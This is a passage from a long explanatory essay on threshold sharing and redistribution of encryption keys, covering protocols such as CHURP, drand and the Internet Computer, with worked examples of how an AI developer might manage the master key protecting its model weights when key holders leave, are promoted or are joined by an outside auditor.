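Maram and colleagues tested CHURP with a committee of 100 on Amazon's cloud servers. A hand-over took 2.92 seconds with all the servers in one region and 4.54 seconds with them spread over several continents. With 1,001 servers in one region, it took about three minutes. These times don't include writing to the blockchain that CHURP uses as its public record. The members exchanged about 2.3 MB, against 5.3 GB for MPSS. Both figures come from runs in which nobody misbehaved. If CHURP detects a fault, it switches to a slower method that can identify and expel the culprit.

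CHURP is awkward for a company partly because it needs at least 2f + 1 members of the old committee to take part, where f is the number of dishonest members it can withstand. A company with ten holders that wants to withstand four dishonest ones would need nine to take part, whereas Wong and colleagues' protocol needs only five. CHURP's short commitments also rely on a secret number that somebody has to create and destroy before the system starts. If a copy survives, whoever has it can cheat. CHURP has an extra check and a fallback for this, but the fallback withstands fewer faulty members.

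Maram and colleagues assume that messages arrive within a known time, and Yurek and colleagues drop that assumption. When delays have no limit, nobody can tell a slow member from a failed one, so a protocol that expels members after a time limit may expel honest ones and reduce the number of faults it can withstand. In the protocol of Yurek and colleagues, each old member divides its share among the new committee, as in redistribution. The members then agree on a set of these sharings that finished correctly and use only those. Each sharing also guarantees that if one honest member receives a valid share, all the honest members eventually will. The "Forget & Forgive" code lacked this guarantee.

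Yurek and colleagues tested versions that move many keys at once, running all the members on a single laptop. With ten members, each needed about 24 seconds of computing to receive 1,000 keys from one committee and pass them to the next. This fell to about 21 seconds when as many members crashed as the protocol allows. These figures cover only the lowest threshold, which is four for a committee of ten. Another version allows any threshold from four to seven, but needed about 7,700 seconds for 1,000 keys, or nearly eight seconds per key. Over a real network, they expect fewer than 20 rounds of messages at up to 0.4 seconds each, which would add no more than eight seconds.

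The table applies the published limits and formulas to a group of ten.

| Protocol | Assumption about messages | Faulty members it withstands out of ten | Cost for ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Broadcasts reach everyone | Four old, no new | Up to 246 restarts |
| MPSS | Delays are possible, but progress needs timely delivery | Three in each group | About 540 KB if nobody misbehaves |
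| CHURP | Messages arrive within a known time | Four in each group | About 26 KB if nobody misbehaves |
| Yurek and colleagues | Any delay is possible | Three in each group | About 24 seconds of computing for 1,000 keys |

For ten people with one master key, none of these overheads matters. Even MPSS sends less data than a typical photograph contains. The amount of data sent grows with the square of the committee's size in CHURP and with its fourth power in MPSS, which determines what is practical for a blockchain with hundreds of servers. Speed is harder to predict. Bruneau-Queyreix, Zivojinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Verifiable and Complete Secret Sharing*, tested the building block that Yurek and colleagues' protocol relies on, and found that the number of messages alone poorly predicts the delay. In protocols designed to be fast when all goes well, the time spent recovering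 from faults could outweigh everything else.

The fault limits matter much more for small groups. A protocol that allows unlimited delays works only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty. It can withstand one faulty member out of five but none out of three, so it doesn't protect groups that use the common 2-of-3 rule. These protocols also expect most members' devices to be online. With ten old members, Yurek and colleagues' version for many keys waits until seven have finished sharing, so a company whose holders keep smart cards in a safe would have to assemble seven holders.

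A company with five or ten holders can do without most of these measures. It knows who the holders are, can phone a slow one, and can keep the commitments and confirmations in a log that everyone trusts. Wong and colleagues' two checks, a count of the commitments, and a test before erasure deal with the sabotage described here. The more elaborate protocols become useful when servers hold the shares and must hand them over automatically, perhaps every day, with nobody available to investigate a fault.

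### The same risks when replacing the key

Making a new master key removes the need for the key check. The new key is random, so the holders don't have to prove that it matches an old one, and a holder who contributes an unexpected number does no harm. But the old holders have to authenticate the new public half, 245. In redistribution, the newcomers need an authentic value instead, 25, which has been public for as long as the key has existed.

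An old holder can still interfere with the last unwrapping. If holder 1 computes 221⁵⁰ instead of 221⁴⁹, the third machine gets a data key of 272 instead of 13. The machine can detect this immediately by trying 272 on one of the weight files, and can then ask holders 2 and 3 instead. The danger is that the machine skips the test, wraps 272 under the new master key and deletes the old wrapped copy.

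The threshold-raising flaw arises when new keys are made, so every replacement gives a dishonest new holder another chance to exploit it. Redistribution carries the related risk of a high-degree subshare polynomial. Aumasson and Shlomovits also found a different flaw in one signing library's key generation, where a participant could supply faulty parameters because nobody checked them. After a single joint signature, the attacker could learn all the shares that were used. That attack depends on the mathematics of a particular signature scheme and wouldn't affect ElGamal unwrapping, but it shows that a new key needs as much checking as a transferred one.

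Mistakes are easier to recover from with replacement than with redistribution. If the new key is faulty, the company can try again, because the old holders still have their shares and the old wrapped copy still exists. The company can keep the old wrapped copies in a safe for a few days while it tests the new ones. Redistribution is just as easy to reverse until the old holders erase their shares, but the pressure to erase them quickly is greater because a quorum of old shares still gives the current master key.

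## Who can order a change, and what happens when too few holders remain

The checks against sabotage confirm that the new holders have received the right key, but not that the old holders were authorized to hand it over.

### A quorum can give the key away

Desmedt and Jajodia proved that any quorum under the old rule can pass the key to any new holders under any new rule. Suppose holders 1 and 2, with the shares 49 and 56, share the key with three people outside the company. Holder 1 deals from 49 + 6x and holder 2 from 56 + 4x, and the outsiders end up with the shares 50, 58 and 66. These lie on 42 + 8x, so any two of the outsiders can use the key. Holder 3 receives no message. If holders 1 and 2 keep their old shares, those still work with holder 3's 63, so testing the old shares would not reveal the transfer.

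If the company assembles its master key for each use, letting a quorum deal subshares adds little to what the quorum can already do, because whoever controls the machine can copy the key, 42. It matters more when the shares are on smart cards and the holders use threshold decryption. If the cards can only compute c⁴⁹ and c⁵⁶, holders 1 and 2 can unwrap one data key at a time. If the cards can also deal subshares, the same two people can give away the master key, and with it every data key it protects, including future ones.

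Replacing the master key also requires a quorum of the old holders, and that quorum could wrap the data key for anyone. A rogue quorum gives away less this way, because outsiders get only the data keys unwrapped in that session.

An HSM contains the whole key, so it can apply one rule for using the key and another for changing the list of approvers, as Google's service does. Splitting the key into shares can't enforce that distinction. If any five of nine holders can use the key, their shares are enough to determine it, even if a rule requires seven signatures for changes.

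The seven-signature rule is still worth having. A 5-of-9 key is safe only while at most four holders are dishonest, and in that case every group of five includes an honest holder who can refuse to deal subshares without a proper order. If five holders conspire, the rule fails, but they can already reconstruct the key. The rule also protects against five honest holders acting on a forged or mistaken instruction, which the shares alone do not prevent.

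### What a proper order contains

To refuse an improper order, holders must be able to recognise a proper one. A useful model is drand, software that produces public random numbers. It is run by a group of organisations called the League of Entropy. Each member's server, or node, has a share of a signing key. A quorum of nodes signs a message at regular intervals, and the hash of the signature is the random number. Users check the signatures against the key's public half, so the League has to keep the same key as members come and go. According to drand's *Concepts*, the key can move even between two groups with no members in common.

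An order to hand over a key needs several things, most of which drand's design includes.

- The order should state the complete new arrangement. drand hashes each group's node list, public keys and threshold together, so changing one member changes the hash, and nodes use the hash to confirm that they are resharing from the right group. A company's order also has to name the new holders' encryption keys. An intruder who substituted their own key for a newcomer's would otherwise receive that person's subshares.
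- The order needs an epoch number, and holders should accept only a higher number than the last. Otherwise someone could resend last year's order, with its genuine signatures, and return the key to people who have since left.
- The new holders should check the commitments against the old ones. drand's nodes do this for each old member's share, which ties the new shares to the old key. A rogue quorum would pass this check.
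- Everyone should be able to read the order in a log, including the holders who are leaving. A log exposes a hand-over that somebody has disguised as official, but a quorum that deals its subshares privately leaves no entry.

Requiring more signatures to order a change than to use the key also prevents conflicting orders, in which two groups of holders name different successors for the same epoch. If five of nine signatures are enough, the two groups may share only one member, who may be dishonest and sign both orders. If a change takes seven, any two groups share at least five members. At most four holders are dishonest, so at least one shared member is honest and will sign only one order per epoch.

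Someone who holds no share can also have the authority to order a change. SSV Network splits the signing keys of Ethereum validators, the accounts that approve that blockchain's transactions, among several operators. Its *Change Operator Set* explains that moving a validator to new operators requires the original ceremony's records and the wallet that signed as owner. The owner therefore decides which operators hold shares. A company could give its board a signing key with the same role, but losing that key would block every change.

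### How one drand operator could have taken the key

drand's *QRL joins The League of Entropy* (2021) describes a quarterly process in which the League evaluates, votes on and admits new members. It has also voted to shrink a group. Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet* records a decision to cut one network from 21 nodes with a threshold of 11 to 14 nodes with a threshold of 8.

The software then applies its own rules to each proposed change. According to the documentation of drand's code, a proposal must list every current node as remaining or leaving, so none can be left out. The new group can't be smaller than the old threshold. Nodes listed as leaving can't accept or reject the proposal. This suits a dismissal, since a dismissed employee shouldn't have a veto, but it also lets the proposer take away an opponent's vote by listing them as leaving. A rejection from a remaining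 node doesn't stop the change either. According to the code's comments, the node that made the proposal should in that case abort and suggest new terms.

For eight months after drand version 2 was released in June 2024, any operator could have accepted new group terms on behalf of the others. This was possible because version 2 used the same network port for the commands operators give their own nodes and the messages nodes send each other (McClurg, 2025, *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*). By resharing repeatedly, a rogue operator could have expelled the other nodes and lowered the threshold until their own nodes were enough to recover the key.

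drand (2020) relaunched its main network with nine nodes. Under drand's published rules, a group of nine with a threshold of five could shrink to five nodes with a threshold of three, and then to three nodes with a threshold of two. An operator who ran two of the last three nodes could then reconstruct the key, even though every share and commitment along the way would be correct.

A League member reported the flaw on 18 February 2025, and the next day the developers issued a corrected version that accepts operators' commands only locally. McClurg is confident that nobody used the flaw on any major installation, because the expulsions would have been obvious. The developers had reviewed every line of the flawed version and paid for an audit of its cryptographic changes, but the review covered 70,000 lines of code. A company might have a similar weakness if it requires five people to use its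 key but lets one administrator's account order the key's redistribution.

### A network that votes on its key holders

The Internet Computer, a blockchain network, separates the decision from the shares more thoroughly. Its machines work in groups called subnets, and each subnet signs its results with a threshold key. People who hold the network's token vote on which machines belong to each subnet through a system called the Network Nervous System, and the machines read the outcome from a registry. The voters have no key shares, and holding a share gives a machine's operator no say over membership.

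When a subnet's membership changes, the old machines redistribute the key to the new ones using the method in Groth's *Non-interactive distributed key generation and key resharing* (2021). Each old machine splits its share into subshares, as in Desmedt and Jajodia's protocol, and encrypts them to the new members. It publishes the encrypted subshares with a proof that anyone can check without learning a subshare, so the recipients don't have to send complaints and wait for answers. This matters because messages may be late, and Internet Computer's *Subnet Keys and Subnet Signatures* rejects most published key-generation methods partly because delays make them fail or become insecure. The public key stays the same, as 25 does in the toy example, so users don't notice the change.

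The proposals, votes and registry are public, so an outsider can trace each machine in a subnet to the vote that put it there. Such records can't show whether a machine that left has erased its share. The votes also bind only machines that run the standard software. Operators with enough shares could run a modified version and hand the key to anyone. A majority of voters could also gradually fill a subnet with their friends' machines.

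### When too few holders remain

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to cancel an election because it couldn't decrypt the votes. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decryption required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. Yung had co-written the 1991 paper that introduced attackers who move between machines, so expertise doesn't prevent such losses. The IACR held the election again, and heise online's *WTF* reports that any two of the three trustees will be enough in future. Two trustees could then collude, but a lost part is less likely to block decryption. If each trustee independently has a one-in-fifty chance of losing their part, the chance that the votes can't be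 decrypted falls from 5.9% to 0.12%.

An election can be run again if its key is lost, but a developer that loses its master key could lose a model that took months to train. Suppose nine people hold the key under a 5-of-9 rule, each has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, and the developer replaces nobody. The key becomes unusable if five or more leave. The chance of that in the first year is the sum of C(9, j)·0.15ʲ·0.85⁹⁻ʲ for j from 5 to 9, which is 0.56%. If the developer still replaces nobody, the chance that it has lost the key rises to 7.4% after two years and 24% after three.

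The table shows how much the risk depends on the threshold, using the same assumptions for one year.

| Rule | Holders who can use the key or give it away | Departures that make it unusable | Chance in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-9 | 3 | 7 | 0.005% |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 | 0.56% |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 7-of-9 | 7 | 3 | 14% |
| 9-of-9 | 9 | 1 | 77% |

The table also applies to the number of signatures needed to approve a change. If a hand-over requires seven signatures, there is a 14% chance that after a year the company can still use its key but can no longer authorise replacement holders. Requiring six would reduce this to 3.4%. Any two groups of six share at least three members, which prevents conflicting orders as long as no more than two holders are dishonest.

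Counting only resignations understates the risk of having too few holders. In May 2023, one of drand's test networks redistributed its key among twelve nodes, with a threshold of seven. *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* (McClurg, 2024) describes the following nine months. Two nodes never completed that resharing. Another organisation didn't upgrade its software and stopped responding. At yet another, a new staff member ran the wrong command and overwrote the node's key pair. That left eight working nodes, one more than the threshold, and when an update then broke some connections, the network stopped for about 45 minutes. Operators may neglect a test network more than a real one. Still, if each holder in a 5-of-9 group independently had a one-in-three chance of dropping out, the chance of losing the key would be 14%.

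Once only four of the nine holders are left, their combined shares reveal nothing about the key, and they can't redistribute it, restore a lost share or re-wrap a data key. A former holder who still has a share could supply the missing one, which is a good reason not to destroy a leaver's card until the successor's share has passed its tests. If a machine still has the data key in memory, the company can wrap it under a new master key there without help from any old holder, provided nobody restarts the machine first. Otherwise, recovery depends on an emergency copy made in advance.

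### How often to redistribute

If the company replaced its leavers every quarter, the chance of losing the key through independent departures would fall from 0.56% a year to about 0.004%. But each redistribution leaves a set of old shares to erase and takes up the holders' time. Karma's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* lists a drand resharing for every quarter, the last at the end of 2026. McClurg wrote that the League's members were suffering from "ceremony fatigue" after a run of such events, some of which required them to be up very early or very late. The second version of the software lets members join at any time within a week.

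Resharings also fail fairly often. drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020) reports that an attempt on 9 December to go from 18 nodes to 22 hit a bug, and drand completed the change a week later. The network kept producing random numbers throughout. That July, drand planned to reduce a test network to nine nodes but ended up with eight (drand, 2020). A company that waits until it has only one spare share may not have time for a second attempt.

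The best time to redistribute is when a holder leaves. With nine holders and 15% turnover, one or two people leave in a typical year. Suppose again that each remaining holder has a 10% chance of failing to erase an old share. If the company redistributes after one departure, the chance that five old shares survive is about 0.5%. If it waits until two people have left, the chance is 2.6%, because both leavers' shares count towards the same old quorum. Redistributing after each departure therefore reduces the risk of both theft and losing the key.

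One extra redistribution a year, when nobody has left, adds only about 0.1% and limits how long a thief has to collect shares. A quarterly roll call, in which every holder uses their share on a worthless test key, is more valuable because it can reveal a missing share before it is needed. The IACR discovered its missing key only when it needed the result.

### When holders leave together

These figures assume that holders leave for unrelated reasons, but staff can also threaten to leave together, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November, staff wrote to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. According to the letter, Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatures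 at the outset, including several executives. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

The signatories only threatened to leave. City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* quotes their letter as saying that they "may choose to resign". Altman returned later that week and the mass departure never happened. The reports also don't cover how OpenAI guarded its weights. But if a company with the same 770 employees had chosen nine key holders at random, there would be a 76% chance that all nine had signed, and less than two chances in a million that five of them had not.

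Under a 5-of-9 rule, any five holders are both a quorum and a blocking set. If five left for the same employer, they could still use or redistribute the key, and the four who stayed could do neither. Shamir's preferred arrangement, n = 2t − 1, always gives any t holders this power. A higher threshold makes it harder for leavers to use the key but easier for the company to lose access, and a lower one does the reverse. Under a 7-of-9 rule, neither the five leavers nor the four who stayed could use the key.

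Frequent redistribution doesn't help much when many holders leave at once, because the list of signatories grew from 500 to more than 700 within a day. Suppose ordinary turnover creates a 0.56% yearly risk of losing the key. Adding a 1% yearly chance of a crisis in which each holder has a 90% chance of leaving raises that risk to 1.6%. Replacing leavers every quarter nearly eliminates the risk from ordinary turnover but doesn't reduce the 1% risk from a crisis.

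In a crisis of this kind, people also dispute who has the authority to order a change. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to appoint a chief executive, but almost all employees rejected their choice. If the company's rule had required both a board signature and a quorum of staff, neither side could have moved the key without the other. If it had required only a quorum of staff, the holders could have sent the key wherever they liked.

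Choosing holders who wouldn't all resign for the same reason reduces the risk. If only four of the nine worked for the company, all four could leave on the same day without taking the key or making it unusable. But the other five, all outsiders, could use the key without the company's consent.

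## Departures, promotions and new approval rules at an AI developer

AI developers say little publicly about who controls the keys to their stored weights. They describe encryption and rules for approving access, but not how they would transfer a key when one of its holders leaves.

### What developers say about stored weights

In 2024, the policy research institute RAND published a report on securing model weights. It focused on weights because anyone who steals them gets the product of the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing, and can misuse the model almost without restraint. RAND wanted developers and policymakers to share a vocabulary for threats and defences, and listed urgent measures for developers. In a follow-up, RAND studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors to find lessons for AI.

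In *Frontier model security* (2023), Anthropic proposed that nobody should have standing access to critical systems, and that anyone who needs access should ask a colleague for it, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. By May 2025, Anthropic had automated this for its own model weights. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation, and the permission then expires automatically.

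Anthropic designed this security standard to stop most attackers, but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic made this exclusion in May 2025, according to its record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). Before then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Many holders of a master key would probably count as sophisticated insiders, so a shared key would address a threat that the 2025 standard left out. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3.4 is dated 8 July 2026 (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

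OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes a service called AccessManager. Several people must approve access to storage that contains model weights, and the permission expires after a set period. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* adds that OpenAI keeps passwords and other secrets in key management services. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires approval from more than one person, and keeps detailed logs.

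Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's 2025 account mentions splitting a master key into shares or replacing the people who hold them. Google DeepMind, whose safety policy is one of twelve that the evaluation organisation METR compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, isn't publicly known to use shared custody either. Any of the three may still use it, since OpenAI calls its list of measures incomplete and Anthropic (2026) says it removed details from the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, partly to avoid informing attackers.

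In an approval system, software counts the approvals and grants access, so someone who controls that software may be able to bypass the approvers. If a key is instead shared under a 4-of-7 rule, three holders can't unwrap the data key, whatever software they control.

### Employees who took secrets

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, took AI secrets before leaving the company. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded the material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023.

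In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out part of the conviction in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge overturned the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison for the trade-secret thefts. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

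The files Linwei Ding stole from Google covered its AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The published lists of stolen files don't include model weights. Splitting the key to Google's weights would have made no difference, since Ding copied documents he could already read.

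Ding stopped uploading stolen files about eight months before he left, so a review of his last 90 days of file access would have missed all the thefts. Before treating a key holder's departure as routine, a developer should check that person's activity at least as far back as the creation of the current data key.

Another case involves a current employee who has been charged but not convicted. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, US agents arrested OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan in October 2026 and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him.

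The reported allegations don't involve weights, and a shared key wouldn't have prevented the recording. But key holders who read out passphrases in a bugged room could weaken their cards' protection. Anthropic's 2024 security plans included regular sweeps for surveillance devices.

Former OpenAI staff said they weren't surprised when the company found the recorder, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some employees had complained for years that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI says the shared code store doesn't contain the models' weights, and that the company keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access (Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026)). If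 so, employees who could see the code did not necessarily have access to the weights.

Neither case involves a key holder stealing weights, so they don't show how often shared custody would prevent theft. They do suggest that an insider's easiest target may be something the custody group doesn't protect.

### A routine departure

Suppose a developer shares its master key among seven employees under a 4-of-7 rule, so any four can use the key or block its use. The holders keep their shares on smart cards and use threshold decryption with an ElGamal key pair. The developer stores the wrapped data key separately from the weight files.

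If Holder 7 resigns on good terms and the company finds nothing unusual in the logs, it can keep its master key and redistribute the key shares.

1. The company posts an order in a log that all the holders can read. It names the six remaining holders, the successor, the rule and the new epoch number. The old holders confirm the successor's encryption key in person.
2. Any four old holders deal subshares to the seven new holders, 28 in all. Holder 7 may help but doesn't have to.
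3. The new holders check their subshares, confirm the result in the log, and test their new shares on a worthless key.
4. The six remaining holders erase their old shares and subshares. The company collects holder 7's card and destroys it in front of witnesses.
5. The company closes holder 7's accounts and withdraws any permission to approve access to the weights.

At most three old shares can safely remain, so if holder 7 leaves with the card, at least four of the other six holders must erase theirs. It's best to finish the tests before holder 7's last day, so that all seven old shares are still available if something goes wrong.

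The public half of the master key, the wrapped data key and the weight files all stay the same. A company that prefers to follow the payment-card rules could replace the master key instead. It would then have to re-wrap the data key, but the weight files would still stay the same.

### A hostile departure or a copied share

Suppose the company dismisses holder 7 and suspects that somebody has copied their share. One share reveals nothing about the key, and a thief would need three more to reconstruct it. But the company may not know whether the thief has copied others, so it is safer to replace the master key and erase the old shares.

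1. The company suspends holder 7's accounts, collects the card if it can, and stops all use of the master key that can wait.
2. The six remaining holders create a new master key under a 4-of-6 rule. They don't wait for the company to choose a successor.
3. Any four of them use their old shares to re-wrap the data key under the new master key. With ElGamal, they can do this without exposing the data key.
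4. The holders test the new wrapped copy. The company then deletes every old wrapped copy, and all six holders erase their old shares.
5. Investigators check whether holder 7 could have obtained the data key. If they can't rule it out, the company re-encrypts the weights.
6. Once the company has chosen a successor, any four holders create a seventh share of the new key. Nobody else's share has to change, and the rule becomes 4-of-7 again.

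The case for replacing the key grows stronger with the number of suspects. If the company only redistributed the old key, it would depend on the remaining holders to erase their old shares. If each of them independently fails to do so one time in ten, as before, the chance that a quorum of old shares survives is 1.6% with one suspect, 8% with two and 34% with three. With three suspects, all four remaining holders must erase their shares to prevent this.

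If three holders are suspects, the re-wrapping also needs every remaining holder. If four are suspects, they can use the old master key together, and the remaining three can't unwrap anything. The company then has to rely on an emergency copy or a server that still has the data key in memory. It should also re-encrypt the weights, because the four suspects could have unwrapped the data key.

### A promotion that adds weight

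If holder 2 becomes head of security and the company wants this person's approval to count twice, any four holders can create a second share for holder 2 without changing the four-share threshold. Nobody else's share changes, and nothing needs to be erased. But holder 2 then needs only two colleagues, instead of three, to use the key.

To keep the minimum at four people, the company has to raise the threshold to five of eight shares. Holder 2 and any three colleagues can then use the key, as can any five of the other six holders. The smallest group that can block the key's use falls from four people to three, holder 2 and any two others.

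1. Whoever has authority over the rule approves the change and records it in the log.
2. Any four old holders redistribute the key under the new rule. Each deals eight subshares, two of them to holder 2.
3. The holders test the new shares twice, once with holder 2 and three colleagues and once with five of the others.
4. All seven holders erase their old shares and subshares.

Holders must destroy at least four old shares, or four people could keep using the old rule without holder 2. Because holders are giving up some of their influence, the company should have witnesses watch them destroy the old cards. The data key and weight files don't change.

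Some promotions are a reason to take away a holder's share. If holder 2's new job includes running the machine that receives the unwrapped data key, holder 2 can copy the key each time a quorum unwraps it. It would be safer to give the share to someone else, using the same steps as for a routine departure.

If holder 2 keeps both shares and later leaves, the company loses two of its eight shares. The remaining six holders can still meet the threshold of five, with one share to spare. But a thief who obtained both of holder 2's shares would need only three more.

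### A required share for an auditor or board committee

In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). The added outside scrutiny could one day extend to the developers' keys.

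Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

As far as is known, neither the accord nor the evaluator pledges require anyone to hold a key share, so the following is a hypothetical extension of them.

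The companies already have bodies that might take on such a role. OpenAI presents important changes to its governance framework to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, approve the choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports.

The strictest rule would require the auditor and any four of the seven staff holders. The auditor could then block any use of the key, but losing the auditor's card would also block it. The company also couldn't appoint a new auditor without the old one's help, because every group able to redistribute the key would include the old auditor. A more practical rule would require any four of the seven staff, plus either the auditor or two of three board committee members.

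1. The company records the new rule, and the staff holders check the encryption keys of the auditor and committee members in person.
2. Any four staff holders redistribute the key. Each splits their old share into an outside part and a staff part. They send the outside part to the auditor and also share it among the committee members so that any two can recover it. They share the staff part among the seven staff under a 4-of-7 rule.
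3. The holders test one group with the auditor and another with two committee members. They also check that four staff holders can't unwrap the test key alone.
4. All seven staff holders destroy their old shares and subshares while the auditor watches.

In a small example modulo 97, the old shares of 42 lie on the curve 42 + 3x + x² + 2x³. Holders 1 to 4 have the shares 48, 68, 17 and 4, and their multipliers are 4, −6, 4 and −1. Each holder splits their share into an outside part and a staff part. The outside parts are 10, 5, 20 and 30, which the auditor combines as 4·10 − 6·5 + 4·20 − 30 to get 60. The staff parts are 38, 63, 94 and 71, which combine in the same way to 79. The staff can recover 79, but they need the auditor or the committee to supply the 60, since 79 + 60 is 42 modulo 97.

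The auditor has to be sure that at least four old shares are gone, because any four are still enough to recover 42. The auditor learns little from watching the holders destroy their cards if the company has ever assembled the master key on an ordinary machine, because someone could have copied it from there.

An outside share also makes the key harder to use in a hurry. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of being reachable on a given day, independently of the others. At least four of the seven staff can then be reached on 97% of days. If the auditor must also take part, the key can be used on 77% of days. Letting two of three committee members stand in for the auditor raises this to 95%.

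Because the committee can stand in for the auditor, the company can replace an auditor it has fallen out with. Four staff and two committee members redistribute the key, and the staff then erase their old shares. Even if the former auditor keeps the number 60, it is useless without a quorum of old staff shares.

Requiring an auditor's share would restrain staff who act against the company much more than the company itself. The company's servers need the data key to run the model, and its engineers could save a copy of that key or of the readable weights. Neither the auditor's share nor a new master key would stop them. An evaluator checking how a company trains or uses its models therefore needs access to records and systems, whether or not they hold a share. Holding a share might also compromise an auditor's independence, since the company would need the auditor's help for its ordinary work.

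The table compares the four changes for the 4-of-7 group.

| Change | Method | Who must take part | What the company must have destroyed | Does it touch the weight files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine departure | Redistribute the same master key | Any four old holders, and all seven new ones to receive shares | Old shares, so that at most three survive, and the subshares | No |
| Hostile departure or copied share | Create a new master key and re-wrap the data key | Four of the six remaining holders to unwrap, and all six to create the new key | Every old wrapped data key, and the six remaining holders' old shares | Only if the data key may have leaked |
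| Promotion with a second share | Redistribute under a 5-of-8 rule | Any four old holders, and all seven to receive new shares | At least four old shares, preferably all seven, and the subshares | No |
| Required outside share | Redistribute under the combined rule | Any four staff holders, and all staff, the auditor and committee members to receive shares | At least four old staff shares, preferably all seven, and the subshares | No |

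### When the company has to re-encrypt

Re-encryption is unavoidable when an unauthorised person may have the data key, since new shares and a new master key leave that key in use. Any of these events should lead a company to re-encrypt its weights:

- An intruder controlled a machine while it had the data key in readable form.
- Somebody outside the company's control may have both a quorum of old shares and an old wrapped data key.
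- The data key turns up in a log file, a memory dump or an unprotected backup.

The company has to wrap the new data key under a master key that the suspects can't use. If the thief already has some of the old encrypted files, re-encryption protects only the model versions that the thief hasn't copied.

A company can't expect to notice the data key leaving its network. Anthropic limits outgoing traffic partly because model weights are so large that moving them takes time. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabits per second, 2 TB of weights would take about 18 days to leave, while the 32-byte data key would take less than a thousandth of a second. Traffic limits can still give the company time to re-encrypt the weights, since a thief with only the data key needs the files too. Finding and replacing all the copies would take up most of that time.

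### Weights that a server has already decrypted

Shared custody protects weights in storage. When a server decrypts them to train the model or answer users, anyone who controls that server may be able to copy them without a key share or the data key.

Special hardware can narrow this gap. In 2024 OpenAI proposed that AI chips prove their identity cryptographically, and that weights stay encrypted until loaded onto those chips (The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*). According to SecurityWeek, RAND recommends confidential computing, in which a machine processes decrypted data only inside a heavily protected environment. A custody group could agree to unwrap the data key only for machines that pass such a check. The company would still have to trust the chip's maker and the software inside the protected environment.

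Developers also try to isolate the servers. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves an internet connection. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, though it planned to finish the first phase of its research into them. In October, as it was building more of its own data centres, Anthropic (2026) added goals for their physical security and the security of the platforms that run on them.

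The outside companies that operate the servers are another concern. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that executives at Google, Amazon or Microsoft could have a motive to steal Anthropic's weights and could succeed. The post says that Anthropic disagrees. It also objects to counting nearly all employees of these providers as insiders, which would put them outside what Anthropic's 2025 standard covers. Either way, splitting the master key among Anthropic's own staff wouldn't stop someone who could read the memory of a server running the model.

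A busy service also can't wait for four people each time a server restarts, so the developer has to give its servers an automatic way to get the data key, for example through an HSM that unwraps it for approved machines. A thief will probably attack this route first because it bypasses the custody group. But the developer can give each model version its own data key and keep unreleased models, retired models and offline backups out of the automatic system, so that decrypting those files would require approval from four holders.
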